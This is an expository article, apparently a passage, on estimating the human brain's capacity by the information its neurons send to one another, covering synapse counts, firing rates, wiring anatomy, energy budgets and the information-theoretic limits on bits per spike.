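# Communication bandwidth as a measure of the human brain's capacity

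## Brains and computers as systems that move information

Estimates of the human brain's capacity are usually given in operations per second, by analogy with the arithmetic speed of a computer. Communication bandwidth instead measures how much information the parts of the brain send to one another each second, and over what distance. Engineers know both quantities for computers, so an estimate of the brain's internal traffic makes it possible to compare a brain with a processor or a supercomputer without first settling what counts as an operation in living tissue. The approach is newer than operation counting, and only a handful of people have worked on it.

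### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell that specialises in receiving and sending signals. Branching extensions called dendrites collect signals, mostly from other neurons. A single long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signals away from the cell body. The far end of the axon splits into many branches, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction where a gap of about 20 nanometres separates it from another cell.

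A neuron sends spikes, or action potentials, down its axon. It maintains a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions, and incoming signals push this voltage up or down. If the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps for about a millisecond. The jump triggers another in the next stretch of axon, and so on down every branch. When the spike reaches a synapse, it lets calcium into the axon's tip, which can make small sacs there release a chemical into the gap. The chemical opens channels in the receiving neuron and shifts its voltage slightly towards or away from its threshold. Neuroscientists call the typical size of this shift the synapse's weight.

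When a spike reaches a synapse, whether it triggers the release of a chemical is a matter of chance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, cites release probabilities below one in ten at some sites and above nine in ten at others. Estimates of brain traffic generally count each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one synaptic event, whether or not any chemical is released.

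They also leave out the brain's other signals. Neurons release larger molecules that drift through the tissue, some cells exchange current directly, and non-neuronal cells called glia also send signals. Most of these channels are slow or poorly targeted. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a neuron has to fire several hundred spikes to release a single packet of one of these larger molecules. He thinks these channels probably carry little information compared with axons and dendrites, though he is less sure about the direct electrical connections.

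### Memory, communication and operations

The computer scientist Paul Christiano set out the general framework in conversations with Carlsmith, which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. Most theoretical models of a computer include the same broad kinds of resources: memory (the data it can store), communication (the information it can send between its parts), and operations (the steps it performs on the data once they arrive). In the brain, synaptic weights hold much of the stored information, and axons carry most of the communication. The operations are harder to identify, but they include whatever process determines, from thousands of inputs, whether a neuron fires.

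A shortage of one resource leaves the others partly unused. The V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2017 and that Christiano used as his yardstick, can perform about 10^14 arithmetic operations per second, and its memory can supply about 10^12 bytes per second. It must therefore do about a hundred operations on every byte it fetches to stay busy. On a task that needs one operation per byte, the arithmetic units are idle 99% of the time, and doubling their number would not speed up the task. Faster memory likewise doesn't help a processor that has too few arithmetic units.

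A computer can sometimes make up for a shortage of one resource by using more of another. Carlsmith mentions the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

Carlsmith gives his estimates in operations per second and assumes that memory and communication are available in whatever amounts the operations require. He states that one therefore can't tell from these estimates which actual computers could match a brain.

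### Bandwidth, latency and distance

Bandwidth is the amount of information a system can move per second over a given distance. Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a lorry full of hard drives has enormous bandwidth but a latency of hours. Both generally get worse as the distance grows.

In computers, bandwidth starts to fall within centimetres. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second between its processor and its own memory, but only about 3 × 10^11 over its links to other chips. Moving data farther also takes more energy. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, cite figures of about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Latency grows with distance too. Light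 covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a message to a machine 30 metres away across a computer room takes at least 100 nanoseconds, during which a processor running at 1.5 billion cycles per second completes 150 cycles.

Neurons within a patch of cortex reach their neighbours through short, thin branches. Signals between distant regions travel through white matter, the bundles of axons under the cortex, where a fatty sheath called myelin speeds up the spikes. Long-range connections are scarce. McCaslin (2018) estimated that myelinated fibres make up about 20% of the total length of the brain's wiring. According to the review *Making BREAD*, two distant cortical neurons are extremely unlikely to be directly connected, although a path of only a few connections usually links them. Thin axons without myelin carry spikes at around a metre per second or less, so a spike takes about a millisecond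 or more to travel one millimetre. In a myelinated axon that conducts at ten metres per second, a spike travels ten centimetres in about ten milliseconds.

These delays are very long by the standards of electronics, and they allow a computer simulation of the brain some leeway in timing. Christiano pointed out that a neuron's spikes cannot affect its own inputs until the signals have had time to travel out and back. A program could collect a neuron's inputs over that period and compute its spikes all at once.

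A bandwidth figure for the brain means little unless it specifies a distance. Christiano gave one figure for communication among the roughly ten million neurons nearest to a given neuron and another, a hundred times smaller, for communication across the whole brain. He matched distances in the brain to distances in a machine by the stored information within reach. A V100's own memory corresponds to the information stored in the synapses that short connections can reach, and the memory of a cluster of V100s corresponds to what long connections can reach. This seems sensible, since a centimetre in the brain has no natural equivalent on a circuit board. At the smallest scales, moving information is hard to distinguish from computing with it, and Christiano remarked that a multiplication is, in some sense, mostly communication.

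### The first communication-based estimates

The method dates from May 2015, when AI Impacts, a research group that studies how soon advanced AI might arrive, published an estimate of communication within the brain in the units of a supercomputer benchmark. ScienceAlert's *your brain is still 30 times more powerful than the best supercomputers* credits the work to Katja Grace and Christiano. Christiano's later conversations with Carlsmith develop an idea he had helped start. Carlsmith included a "communication method" as the last of four approaches in his 2020 study. He said that he had not vetted the numbers and hoped that someone else would take the method further.

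AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) gives the main reason for measuring the brain's communication, which is that it is much easier to estimate than computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance communication, and their information content is fairly easy to quantify. But nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so the number of operations it performs can't be estimated with confidence. Spikes are also discrete, which makes them easy to count. The engineering paper *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* treats them as effectively digital signals, and an electrode beside a neuron can register them one by one.

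AI Impacts had other reasons for measuring the brain's communication. Communication tends to limit large computers before arithmetic does, because the wiring needed to keep processors in quick contact grows faster than the number of processors, and the brain seems similar in this respect. Custom chips might also speed up arithmetic far more than communication, which would make a forecast based on communication less likely to be overtaken unexpectedly, though AI Impacts said it had not investigated this. Earlier estimates had all measured computation, so measuring communication would provide a relatively independent check.

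Communication-based and operation-based estimates are only partly independent. Many operation-based estimates, including Carlsmith's main one, first multiply the number of synapses by the average firing rate, as AI Impacts did. They then multiply the result by the number of operations per synaptic event. Communication-based estimates avoid this last factor, which is the most disputed, but an error in the synapse count or the firing rate will push both kinds of estimate in the same direction.

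### How many neurons, how many synapses, how often they fire

The standard figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reconstructed the individual counts from the published statistics and got roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion, and no one has a clear explanation for the gap. The older figure of 100 billion, still common in print, can't be traced to any identifiable study. Together, the two intervals span 61 to 99 billion, a factor of only 1.6, so rounding to 10^11 adds little error compared with the other uncertainties.

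Synapses are harder to count than neurons. They are a few hundred nanometres across, so counting them takes an electron microscope, and they begin to decay soon after death. They are also very unevenly distributed. The cerebral cortex holds only about 16 billion neurons, 19% of the total, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports that a single pyramidal neuron there can form around 30,000 synapses. Most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each.

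AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* bases its estimate of the brain's synapses on the neocortex, the bulk of the cerebral cortex, which has 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. The whole brain therefore has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are proportional to volume, or about 2.3 times as many if they are proportional to energy use, which gives a range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. This range is narrower than the evidence justifies, because AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex. Carlsmith uses the broader textbook range of 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for the average neuron.

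The third input is the firing rate, which direct recordings overstate because electrodes find the cells that are active. By some estimates, at least 90% of neurons fire so rarely that an experimenter would miss them. Recordings from visual cortex gave averages of 3 to 4 spikes per second in anaesthetised cats and 14 to 18 in awake macaques. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* suggests dividing such numbers by about ten.

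The brain's energy use provides a check on firing rates that does not depend on which cells an electrode finds. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy the human cortex uses and how much each spike requires, which gave an average of 0.16 spikes per second per cortical neuron. When he chose every parameter to keep the estimated energy per spike low, he got 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would take more than the whole body. AI Impacts extended his figure to the whole brain, in a calculation it describes as very rough, and settled on 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, though the experts he spoke to tended to assume between 1 and 10. Many older estimates of brain capacity assumed 100 or more, a rate that some neurons can reach in a burst but that the energy supply could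 not sustain as an average.

### Counting a spike once or at every synapse

Suppose a neuron with 5,000 synapses fires once. One can say that it sent one message, or that 5,000 messages arrived. A source count takes the first view and a delivery count the second, much as one might count an email to a mailing list by the sender's outbox or by the recipients' inboxes. For the whole brain, with 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the difference looks like this:

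| Average firing rate | Source count (spikes per second) | Delivery count (synaptic events per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 per second | 10^10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1 per second | 10^11 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| 3 per second | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |

An exact delivery count would multiply each neuron's firing rate by its number of synapses and add up the products. No one has those data, so Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used the average firing rate of neurons in place of the average rate at synapses. This substitution is exact only if neurons that fire more often have, on average, as many synapses as those that fire less often. If granule cells, which have few synapses, fire more than other neurons, the true delivery count is lower than the figure in the table.

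Much of the apparent disagreement between published estimates comes from this choice. In 2015, AI Impacts counted deliveries. Christiano, in the later conversations, counted each spike once and multiplied by the bits it might carry. Because of this choice, two people who agree on every fact about neurons can differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even before choosing between bits and events as a unit.

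The right count depends on the purpose. Someone who knows that a neuron fired already knows what arrived at its 5,000 synapses, apart from chance failures of release. The copies therefore add no information, and the source count is the better measure of how much information the brain sends internally. Counting the copies is useful for measuring the work of delivering them, because the brain must grow a branch to every synapse, and a computer that simulates the brain must find every target in its memory and update it.

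The two quantities can also change independently, as an experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates. They replaced the simple units of ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with units that first process their inputs in several separate branches, as dendrites do. With 16 branches per unit, a network with a quarter as many units in each layer and the same total number of connections performed about as well as the original. The number of signals passing between layers fell by three quarters, but each signal had to reach four times as many connections. This change would help considerably in a machine limited by the capacity of its long links, but not in one limited by fetching connection weights from memory, because the number of weights to fetch would be the same.

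## Anatomical and energy evidence that wiring constrains the brain

AI Impacts chose to measure communication partly because it suspected that communication limits brains, as it limits large computers. If that is right, extra connections or faster axons would improve a brain's performance more than extra processing inside each neuron. Nobody can test this directly by making such changes to a living brain, so the evidence comes from how much space and energy wiring uses, how the wiring is laid out, and how long signals take to travel.

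### The share of the cortex taken up by wiring

Axons and dendrites fill about 60% of the cortex's grey matter, the outer layer that contains the cell bodies and synapses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) compiles dimensions for the human neocortex that give a similar figure. Each cubic millimetre contains about 4 kilometres of axon with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres, and 400 metres of dendrite with an average diameter of 0.9 micrometres. If these are cylinders, axons fill 28% of the volume and dendrites 25%. The whole neocortex contains about 1.9 million kilometres of local axon. White matter makes up 44% of the volume of the human cerebral cortex, so wiring in the grey and white matter together fills roughly three quarters of it.

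The neuroscientist Dmitri Chklovskii and his colleagues explained the 60% as the share that makes signals arrive soonest. Thicker wires conduct faster, but they also push neurons apart, so signals have farther to go. Wen and Chklovskii (2005) restate this argument in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*.

Suppose that the synapses and cell bodies occupy a fixed volume, that the number of connections is fixed, and that signal speed grows as the square root of wire diameter, which is roughly true without myelin. If φ is the fraction of the tissue that is wire, the average delay is proportional to (1 − φ)^(−1/6) × φ^(−1/4). As φ increases, the first factor rises because the tissue swells, and the second falls because thicker wires carry signals faster. The delay is shortest when φ is 3/5.

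The match is striking, but in this model a wire share of 40% or 80% would lengthen the average delay by less than 5%, so natural selection for short delays alone would have favored 60% only weakly. The calculation also treats dendrites purely as wires, although they process signals as well.

### White matter grows faster than grey matter

White matter takes up a larger share of larger brains. In 2000, Kechen Zhang and Terrence Sejnowski reported that across mammals its volume grows as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23. A brain with ten times as much grey matter therefore has about 17 times as much white matter. Two older studies of other sets of species found exponents of 1.22 and 1.24 (cited in Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues, *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, 2010).

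Zhang and Sejnowski derived their exponent from geometry. They assumed that every square millimetre of cortex sends the same number of long-range axons, with the same average thickness, into the white matter. The volume of white matter is then proportional to the area of the cortex times the average length of the axons. Length grows with the width of the brain, or as G^(1/3), where G is the volume of grey matter. The cortex is slightly thicker in larger brains, with thickness growing as about G^0.1, so its area grows as G^0.9 and white matter grows as about G^1.23. If the cortex were equally thick in all mammals, its area would grow in proportion to G, and the exponent for white matter would be 4/3, or about 1.33.

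On this account, white matter grows faster than grey matter simply because the same connections have to reach farther. The derivation assumes that the number of neurons under each square millimetre of cortex is roughly constant. Lennie accepted this assumption in 2003, using a figure of about 100,000, but Bassett and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the assumption no longer seemed realistic.

Later measurements also cast doubt on a single law for all mammals. Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, studied 45 species and found an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex but 1.13 for the cerebellum. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports an exponent of 1.18 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30) in 18 species of monkeys and apes. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compares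 several groups of mammals and concludes that white matter does not follow one universal function of grey matter.

Cortical scaling differs especially sharply between rodents and primates. According to *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, total cortical volume grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore need about 45 times the volume in a rodent but only 9 times the volume in a primate. Long connections take up more space as brains grow, but primates have limited this increase more than a fixed geometrical law would allow. *Beyond scaling* attributes this to a smaller fraction of neurons with long-range connections in larger primate brains.

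### Layout and Rent's rule

In the 1960s, an engineer named Rent noticed that when a block of computer circuitry contains N elements, about k × N^p connections cross its boundary, where k is a constant and p, the Rent exponent, lies between 0 and 1. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* stresses that this is an observed pattern with some scatter and that no underlying theory requires it.

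In a three-dimensional grid where each element connects only to its neighbours, the number of connections leaving a block grows with its surface area, so the exponent p is 2/3. A higher exponent means more long connections. High-performance computer chips have higher exponents than memory chips.

Bassett and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a chip with 440 elements, in the 277-neuron wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, and in two networks of human brain regions. One human network had 1,000 regions and came from scans that trace fibre bundles in five volunteers. The other had 104 regions and was inferred from how the volumes of different regions vary together across 259 people, which is less direct evidence of a connection. The team repeatedly divided each network into halves, cutting as few connections as possible, and counted the connections that crossed each division. The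 Rent exponent was 0.73 for the chip, 0.77 for the worm, and 0.78 and 0.75 for the two human networks.

With an exponent of 0.78, a block with 1,000 times as many elements has about 220 times as many external connections, compared with 100 times as many in a simple grid. The number of connections per element still falls by nearly 80%, so even a network with this many long links has much less capacity per element over long distances than over short ones.

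Bassett and colleagues then rewired the networks on a computer without moving the regions. In the 1,000-region network, random connections were on average 2.4 times as long as the real ones. Rewiring to save wire more than halved the average length, but it also removed much of the long-range structure. Moving the regions while keeping every connection saves wire too. Such a rearrangement cuts the total wiring length of macaque cortex by 32% and that of *C. elegans* by 48%. Brains are thus economical with wire but use considerably more than the minimum, and the obvious explanation is that some long connections are useful enough to justify the extra wire.

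The human data are too coarse to show how individual neurons connect, because each region in the network is centimetres across. *The fractal brain* calls it an open question whether Rent's rule holds in the mammalian neocortex. Bassett and colleagues also convert their exponents into a number of dimensions, which is 3 for a three-dimensional grid. The human networks score 4.1 and 4.5, with margins of error of 1.6 and 2.1, so on this measure the scans do not clearly distinguish the brain from a grid.

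Connections between neurons become sparser very quickly with distance. In Wen and Chklovskii's model, a neuron's wires pass close enough to form synapses with nearly all of the 10,000 or so neurons around it, and about 10 to 30% of these potential synapses exist. The neuron also sends one long axon to a similar group elsewhere, which contains only about a millionth of the neocortex's 10^10 neurons.

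Markov, Ercsey-Ravasz and colleagues (2013), in *Cortical High-Density Counterstream Architectures*, argue that earlier maps missed many of the links between areas of cortex, and that most pairs of areas are connected. The cortex still saves wiring, because distant areas share far fewer axons than neighbouring ones.

### Conduction delay and the thickness of axons

Wen and Chklovskii also calculated how long signals would take if every neuron in a network could connect to every other. A network of n neurons then needs room for n² synapses, so its width and the delay both grow as n^(2/3). If the longest tolerable delay is about a millisecond, the network can have about 10,000 neurons, roughly the number in a cortical column, a small vertical unit of cortex. The delay would be several seconds with the 10^10 neurons of the human neocortex, and 50 milliseconds with a mouse's 10^7.

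If each neuron instead sends one long myelinated axon to another part of the cortex, the delay is about 20 milliseconds in a human and 0.6 milliseconds in a mouse. These figures are reliable only to within about a factor of ten, but the delay of several seconds with all-to-all wiring is longer than 20 milliseconds by a much larger factor, so all-to-all wiring is not feasible for a brain of human size.

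Axon thickness does not affect the delay in this second calculation. In a myelinated axon, signal speed is proportional to diameter. But if long axons make up most of the brain's volume, the width of the brain is also proportional to their diameter. Doubling the thickness of every long axon would therefore double both the speed of the signals and the distance they travel. The delay then grows as the square root of the number of neurons. This is the best evidence for a hard limit on communication, because a brain can speed up some of its long connections by thickening them, but not all of them.

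Thick axons that run through local circuits also push neighbouring neurons apart and lengthen the delays between them. Thickening the local wires cannot make up for this, because conduction speed grows more slowly than diameter. Wen and Chklovskii propose that this is why vertebrate brains keep most of their long axons in separate white matter.

Brains have a few fast axons and many slow ones. Doubling an axon's speed takes four times the cross-section if the axon is myelinated and sixteen times if it isn't. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* adds that thicker axons and thicker myelin use much more energy even when they carry no spikes. As its title indicates, humans have the thicker fibres mainly on long routes, where they save the most time.

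*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the brain's two halves, most axons have similar diameters across species, and only a few are much thicker in larger brains. Delays are therefore longer in larger brains, as *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* also argues. Lack of space partly explains these longer delays, but *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* suggests that they may also be useful. If the brain uses a range of delays, slow axons are weaker evidence of a shortage of space.

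### How much of the brain's energy goes on communication

Cells power signalling with ATP, a molecule that supplies energy. Much of it drives pumps that move ions back across the membrane after a signal. Lennie estimated that one spike in a human cortical neuron uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Of these, 52% go to the currents that the spike triggers in receiving neurons, 33% to transmission along the axon, and 9% to releasing and recycling transmitter. Most of the rest go to the spike's spread through the neuron's own dendrites.

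In Lennie's budget, pumping ions back after spikes, including the ions that flow in the receiving neurons, takes only 13% of the cortex's energy. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons takes 28%, and doing the same for glia takes 10%. About half of the total is unrelated to signalling.

By contrast, Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that cortical computation uses 0.2 watts and long-distance communication more than 20 times as much. In the version published in 2021, they estimated 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much, for communication. The commentary *Brain power* points out that Levy and Calvert categorized energy use by its role in processing information, whereas earlier budgets categorized it by cellular process.

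Levy and Calvert treat computation as the currents through which a neuron's inputs push it towards its threshold. Their figure for communication covers spikes, transmitter release and the energy that keeps axons charged and ready to fire, and it includes white matter. Spikes alone could not use 3.5 watts. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which describes a simulated spiking network, takes 3.09 watts as the total for the cortex's grey matter and attributes about 16% of that, or 0.5 watts, to spikes.

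In Lennie's figures, the share of energy used for communication depends heavily on how communication is defined. He calculated the energy needed to maintain the resting voltage in proportion to membrane area, and axons have about three quarters of a neuron's membrane. The table compares the energy used for communication under three definitions with the energy used by currents in receiving neurons, which is about 7% of the cortex's total.

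| Counted as communication | Share of cortical energy | Ratio to currents in receiving neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending spikes along axons | 5% | 0.6 |
| Sending spikes, and releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 0.8 |
| All of these, and the resting voltage of axons | 28% | 3.7 |

Even the broadest definition gives a ratio well below 35. Much of the gap comes from white matter, which Lennie left out, and from the number of synapses that a spike activates. Lennie assumed 17,500 synapses per neuron and a 50% failure rate, which gives 8,750 successful transmissions per spike. Levy and Calvert assume 2,000 to 2,500, so they estimate much lower energy use in the receiving neurons.

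Estimates for rodents attribute a larger share of energy to spikes than Lennie's 13%, though later estimates have lowered that share. An early estimate for rat cortex, described in the review *Synapses*, attributed 47% to spikes and 34% to currents in receiving neurons. It based the energy used by a spike on measurements from the squid giant axon. Mammalian axons waste fewer ions because their sodium and potassium channels are open together for less time. With this correction, spikes use 21% of the signalling energy in the cerebral cortex, receptors on receiving neurons use 50%, and maintaining resting voltages uses 20%. In the cerebellum, spikes use 17% and maintaining resting voltages uses 54%.

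*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* also attributes the early emphasis on spikes to calculations that assumed too low a probability that a spike releases transmitter. These percentages are not directly comparable with Lennie's because they leave out energy unrelated to signalling, and because the early rat budget assumed 4 spikes per second, whereas Lennie arrived at 0.16.

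Julia Harris and David Attwell concluded in 2012 that white matter uses less energy than grey matter mainly because it has so few synapses. They also found that myelin does not necessarily save energy overall. It reduces the energy each spike uses, but maintaining the resting voltage of the cells that produce it usually takes more energy than the spikes save. Most of the energy used by the brain's fast long-range wiring is therefore needed regardless of how many signals it carries.

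An earlier paper from Levy's group, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), separated communication from computation inside the neuron and assigned 99.998% of the energy use to communication. This ratio of 50,000 to 1 is higher than in any of the studies above. No measurement of the brain's energy use could explain a change from 50,000 to 35. The ratio changed because the two categories were defined differently, and a ratio that depends this much on definitions is poor evidence that communication is the bottleneck.

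### Cannell's argument from the energy of wires

Jacob Cannell tried to avoid the problem of definitions by starting from physics. In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he argued that wires use most of the energy in both brains and processors once components are about as small as the wires between them. He took the smallest energy that can reliably move a bit about a nanometre and scaled it up to a millimetre, which gave 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit. At an average data rate of 10 bits per second, the brain's roughly one billion metres of axons and dendrites would use 0.1 to 1 watt.

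Lennie's figures imply a similar total, about 0.24 watts for all spikes in the local axons of the neocortex, with each spike using nearly 800 femtojoules per millimetre of axon. The agreement is partly luck, because Cannell's high data rate makes up for his low energy use per millimetre. At Lennie's average of 0.16 spikes per second, a rate of 10 bits per second would require every spike to carry more than 60 bits.

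His numbers also do not show that wiring dominates the brain's energy use. He estimated that computation at the synapses needs 0.1 to 1 watt as well, and noted that the two amounts are of nearly the same order of magnitude.

Most of the replies disputed the physics. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* called the model of wire energy non-physical, because losses in a real wire depend on its resistance, its capacitance and the radiation it emits, none of which sets a fixed minimum loss per nanometre. Another pointed to Ethernet cable, which carries 10 billion bits per second in each direction over 100 metres with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is below Cannell's range.

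Cannell conceded that a wire does not need an electron for every nanometre, but said that longer segments would need higher voltages to be reliable. He also showed that his model gives almost exactly the capacitance that the commenter had calculated for a typical chip wire, and he thought this could not be a coincidence. This match supports his figure as an estimate of the energy ordinary wires use, but it does not establish that no wire could use less, and the Ethernet example suggests that some do.

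The post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his claim that reliably erasing a bit takes about 50 times the theoretical minimum energy. That dispute is about how much more efficient physics would allow the brain to be, so its outcome doesn't change how the brain actually divides its energy between wiring and synapses.

Cannell's point about the brain's layout does not depend on the disputed physics. A synapse both stores a connection's weight and applies it, so the weights never have to move, and only each neuron's output travels any distance. A processor that keeps its weights in separate memory has to fetch them, and there are about 10,000 times as many weights as neurons. The brain avoids most of this traffic, so the limits of a conventional computer are weaker evidence about the limits of a brain.

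### From costly wiring to a bottleneck

Wiring can use a large share of the brain's resources without being a bottleneck. Similarly, a haulage firm might spend 90% of its budget on lorries and 10% on drivers and still have a driver for every lorry. If the firm is well run, an extra pound spent on either brings in about the same income. Researchers who argue for a communication limit nevertheless often treat the resources used by wiring as evidence of a bottleneck. *Beyond scaling*, for example, argues that communication's demand for resources grows faster than computation's, until communication becomes the binding constraint on further growth.

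The anatomical evidence is compatible with such a balance. Human brains have about twice as much long-range wire as the layout that needs the least wire for the same number of connections, so the extra wire is presumably useful. The half of signalling energy that goes to receiving neurons is presumably useful too. Synapses also take up space, and in the model that predicts 60% wire, halving the volume of everything other than wire would shorten the average delay by 11%. *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* argues that brains probably give up some computational power to reduce both size and energy use, so wiring is one of several factors that they trade off against each other.

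Measurements of volume, layout, delay and energy can't show that the brain has surplus operations. That would require evidence that dendrites and cell bodies could process many more signals than reach them. Scarce wiring might even require more processing. In the artificial networks of Wu and colleagues, fewer signals passed between layers because each unit did more with its inputs. If real dendrites work the same way, the brain needs less wiring because it performs more operations on each signal, and those operations are fully in use.

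## Theory and recordings: how much information a spike carries

A communication-based estimate requires knowing both the number of spikes and how much information each one carries. A neuron's spikes all have nearly the same height and width, so any information must lie in their timing. Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948 to describe telephone lines and similar links. Applied to a neuron, it sets an upper limit on the information per spike that depends only on how often the neuron fires and how precise its timing is. Recordings show how close real neurons come to that limit.

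### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions an efficient guesser needs to find out which of several outcomes has happened. Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of three bits. If one of them is much more likely than the rest, the entropy is lower, because the guesser can ask about that one first. If outcome i has probability p_i, the entropy H is −Σ p_i log2 p_i.

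Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a neuron that responds to a stimulus, it is

information = H(spikes) − H(spikes, given the stimulus).

The first term is the total variety of spike trains the neuron produces. The second, called the noise entropy, is the variety that remains when the same stimulus is repeated. A neuron that always responds to a given stimulus with the same spikes has no noise entropy, so all its variety carries information. If it fires at random regardless of the stimulus, the two terms are equal and its spikes carry no information.

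Channel capacity is the mutual information that a channel would deliver with the best possible choice of inputs. A neuron in an experiment may deliver far less than its capacity.

### The upper bound for a spike train

Suppose a neuron fires r times per second on average, and a receiver can tell when each spike occurs to within a time dt. Divide time into bins of length dt, short enough that no bin holds more than one spike. Each bin then contains a spike with probability p = r × dt, and its entropy is −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p). When p is small, the second part is close to p log2 e, where e is about 2.718, so the entropy of a bin is about p log2(e/p). A bin holds p spikes on average, and dividing by p gives

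bits per spike ≤ log2(e / (r × dt)).

Dependence between bins would make the spikes partly predictable and lower the entropy, so no spike train with this rate and precision can carry more information. Stevens and Zador, in *Information through a Spiking Neuron*, derive the same formula from the intervals between spikes. For a given average rate, the intervals have the most entropy when the spikes occur at random, like the clicks of a Geiger counter.

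At one spike per second and a precision of one millisecond, the limit is 11.4 bits per spike. Christiano's figure of 10 bits per spike, from his conversations with Open Philanthropy, comes from a slightly simpler calculation. Picking one millisecond out of a thousand takes log2 1,000, or about 10 bits. The other 1.4 bits arise because the number of spikes in a given second is also uncertain.

The table gives the limit in bits per spike for other rates and precisions. The lowest rate is Lennie's estimate of the average rate in the human cortex. The entries use the full expression for the entropy of a bin because the shortcut is inaccurate when bins often contain a spike.

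| Average firing rate | Precision 10 ms | Precision 1 ms | Precision 1 microsecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 per second | 10.7 | 14.1 | 24.0 |
| 1 per second | 8.1 | 11.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 per second | 2.0 | 5.7 | 15.7 |

Timing precision matters surprisingly little, because the information per spike grows only with the logarithm of precision. Timing that is a thousand times finer adds 10 bits per spike at any firing rate, which less than doubles the total at one spike per second. Each spike also carries less information as the firing rate rises, because a more likely spike is less informative. A neuron firing 50 times per second can send 286 bits per second, compared with 11.4 for one firing once per second, so 50 times as many spikes carry only 25 times as much information.

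MacKay and McCulloch made the first calculation of this kind in 1952. At the time, many researchers likened the nervous system to a digital computer in which each time slot holds a one or a zero. With slots of one millisecond, about the shortest possible gap between spikes, a neuron could send at most 1,000 bits per second. MacKay and McCulloch calculated how much it could send if the lengths of the gaps carried the message. They took 0.05 milliseconds as the smallest meaningful difference, because in recordings the delay between an incoming spike and the spike it triggered varied by less than that. For a sensory neuron firing 50 times per second, with gaps spread evenly between 4 and 36 milliseconds, each gap can have one of 640 distinguishable lengths, so each spike carries 9.3 bits. For neurons firing much faster, they put the maximum at 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second.

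*Transmission of information by the axon* concludes that irregular, Geiger-like firing does slightly better than evenly spread gaps, and the formula above gives 10.1 bits for it at the same rate and precision. MacKay and McCulloch did not believe that the brain uses either of the schemes they compared. They argued only that efficiency gives no reason to expect a binary code, and that a nervous system would be unlikely to waste all the capacity that timing offers.

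These limits generously assume that nothing inside the neuron is random, so that every difference in spike timing reflects a difference in the neuron's inputs, and that the receiving neurons can detect differences as small as dt. Stevens and Zador point out that without some limit on precision, a single spike could carry any message in the decimal digits of its arrival time.

Stevens and Zador also tested whether a plausible spiking mechanism could approach the bound. Their model neuron sums its inputs, which decay over time, and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. With no noise and a precision of one millisecond, it came close to the bound when the average gap between spikes matched the decay time, which was 50 milliseconds in their example. In pilot recordings from slices of hippocampus, real neurons reached 6.3 bits per spike. Those neurons received current injected into the cell body,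 so the result describes the cell's spike generator without synaptic noise.

### The direct method and the fly's H1 neuron

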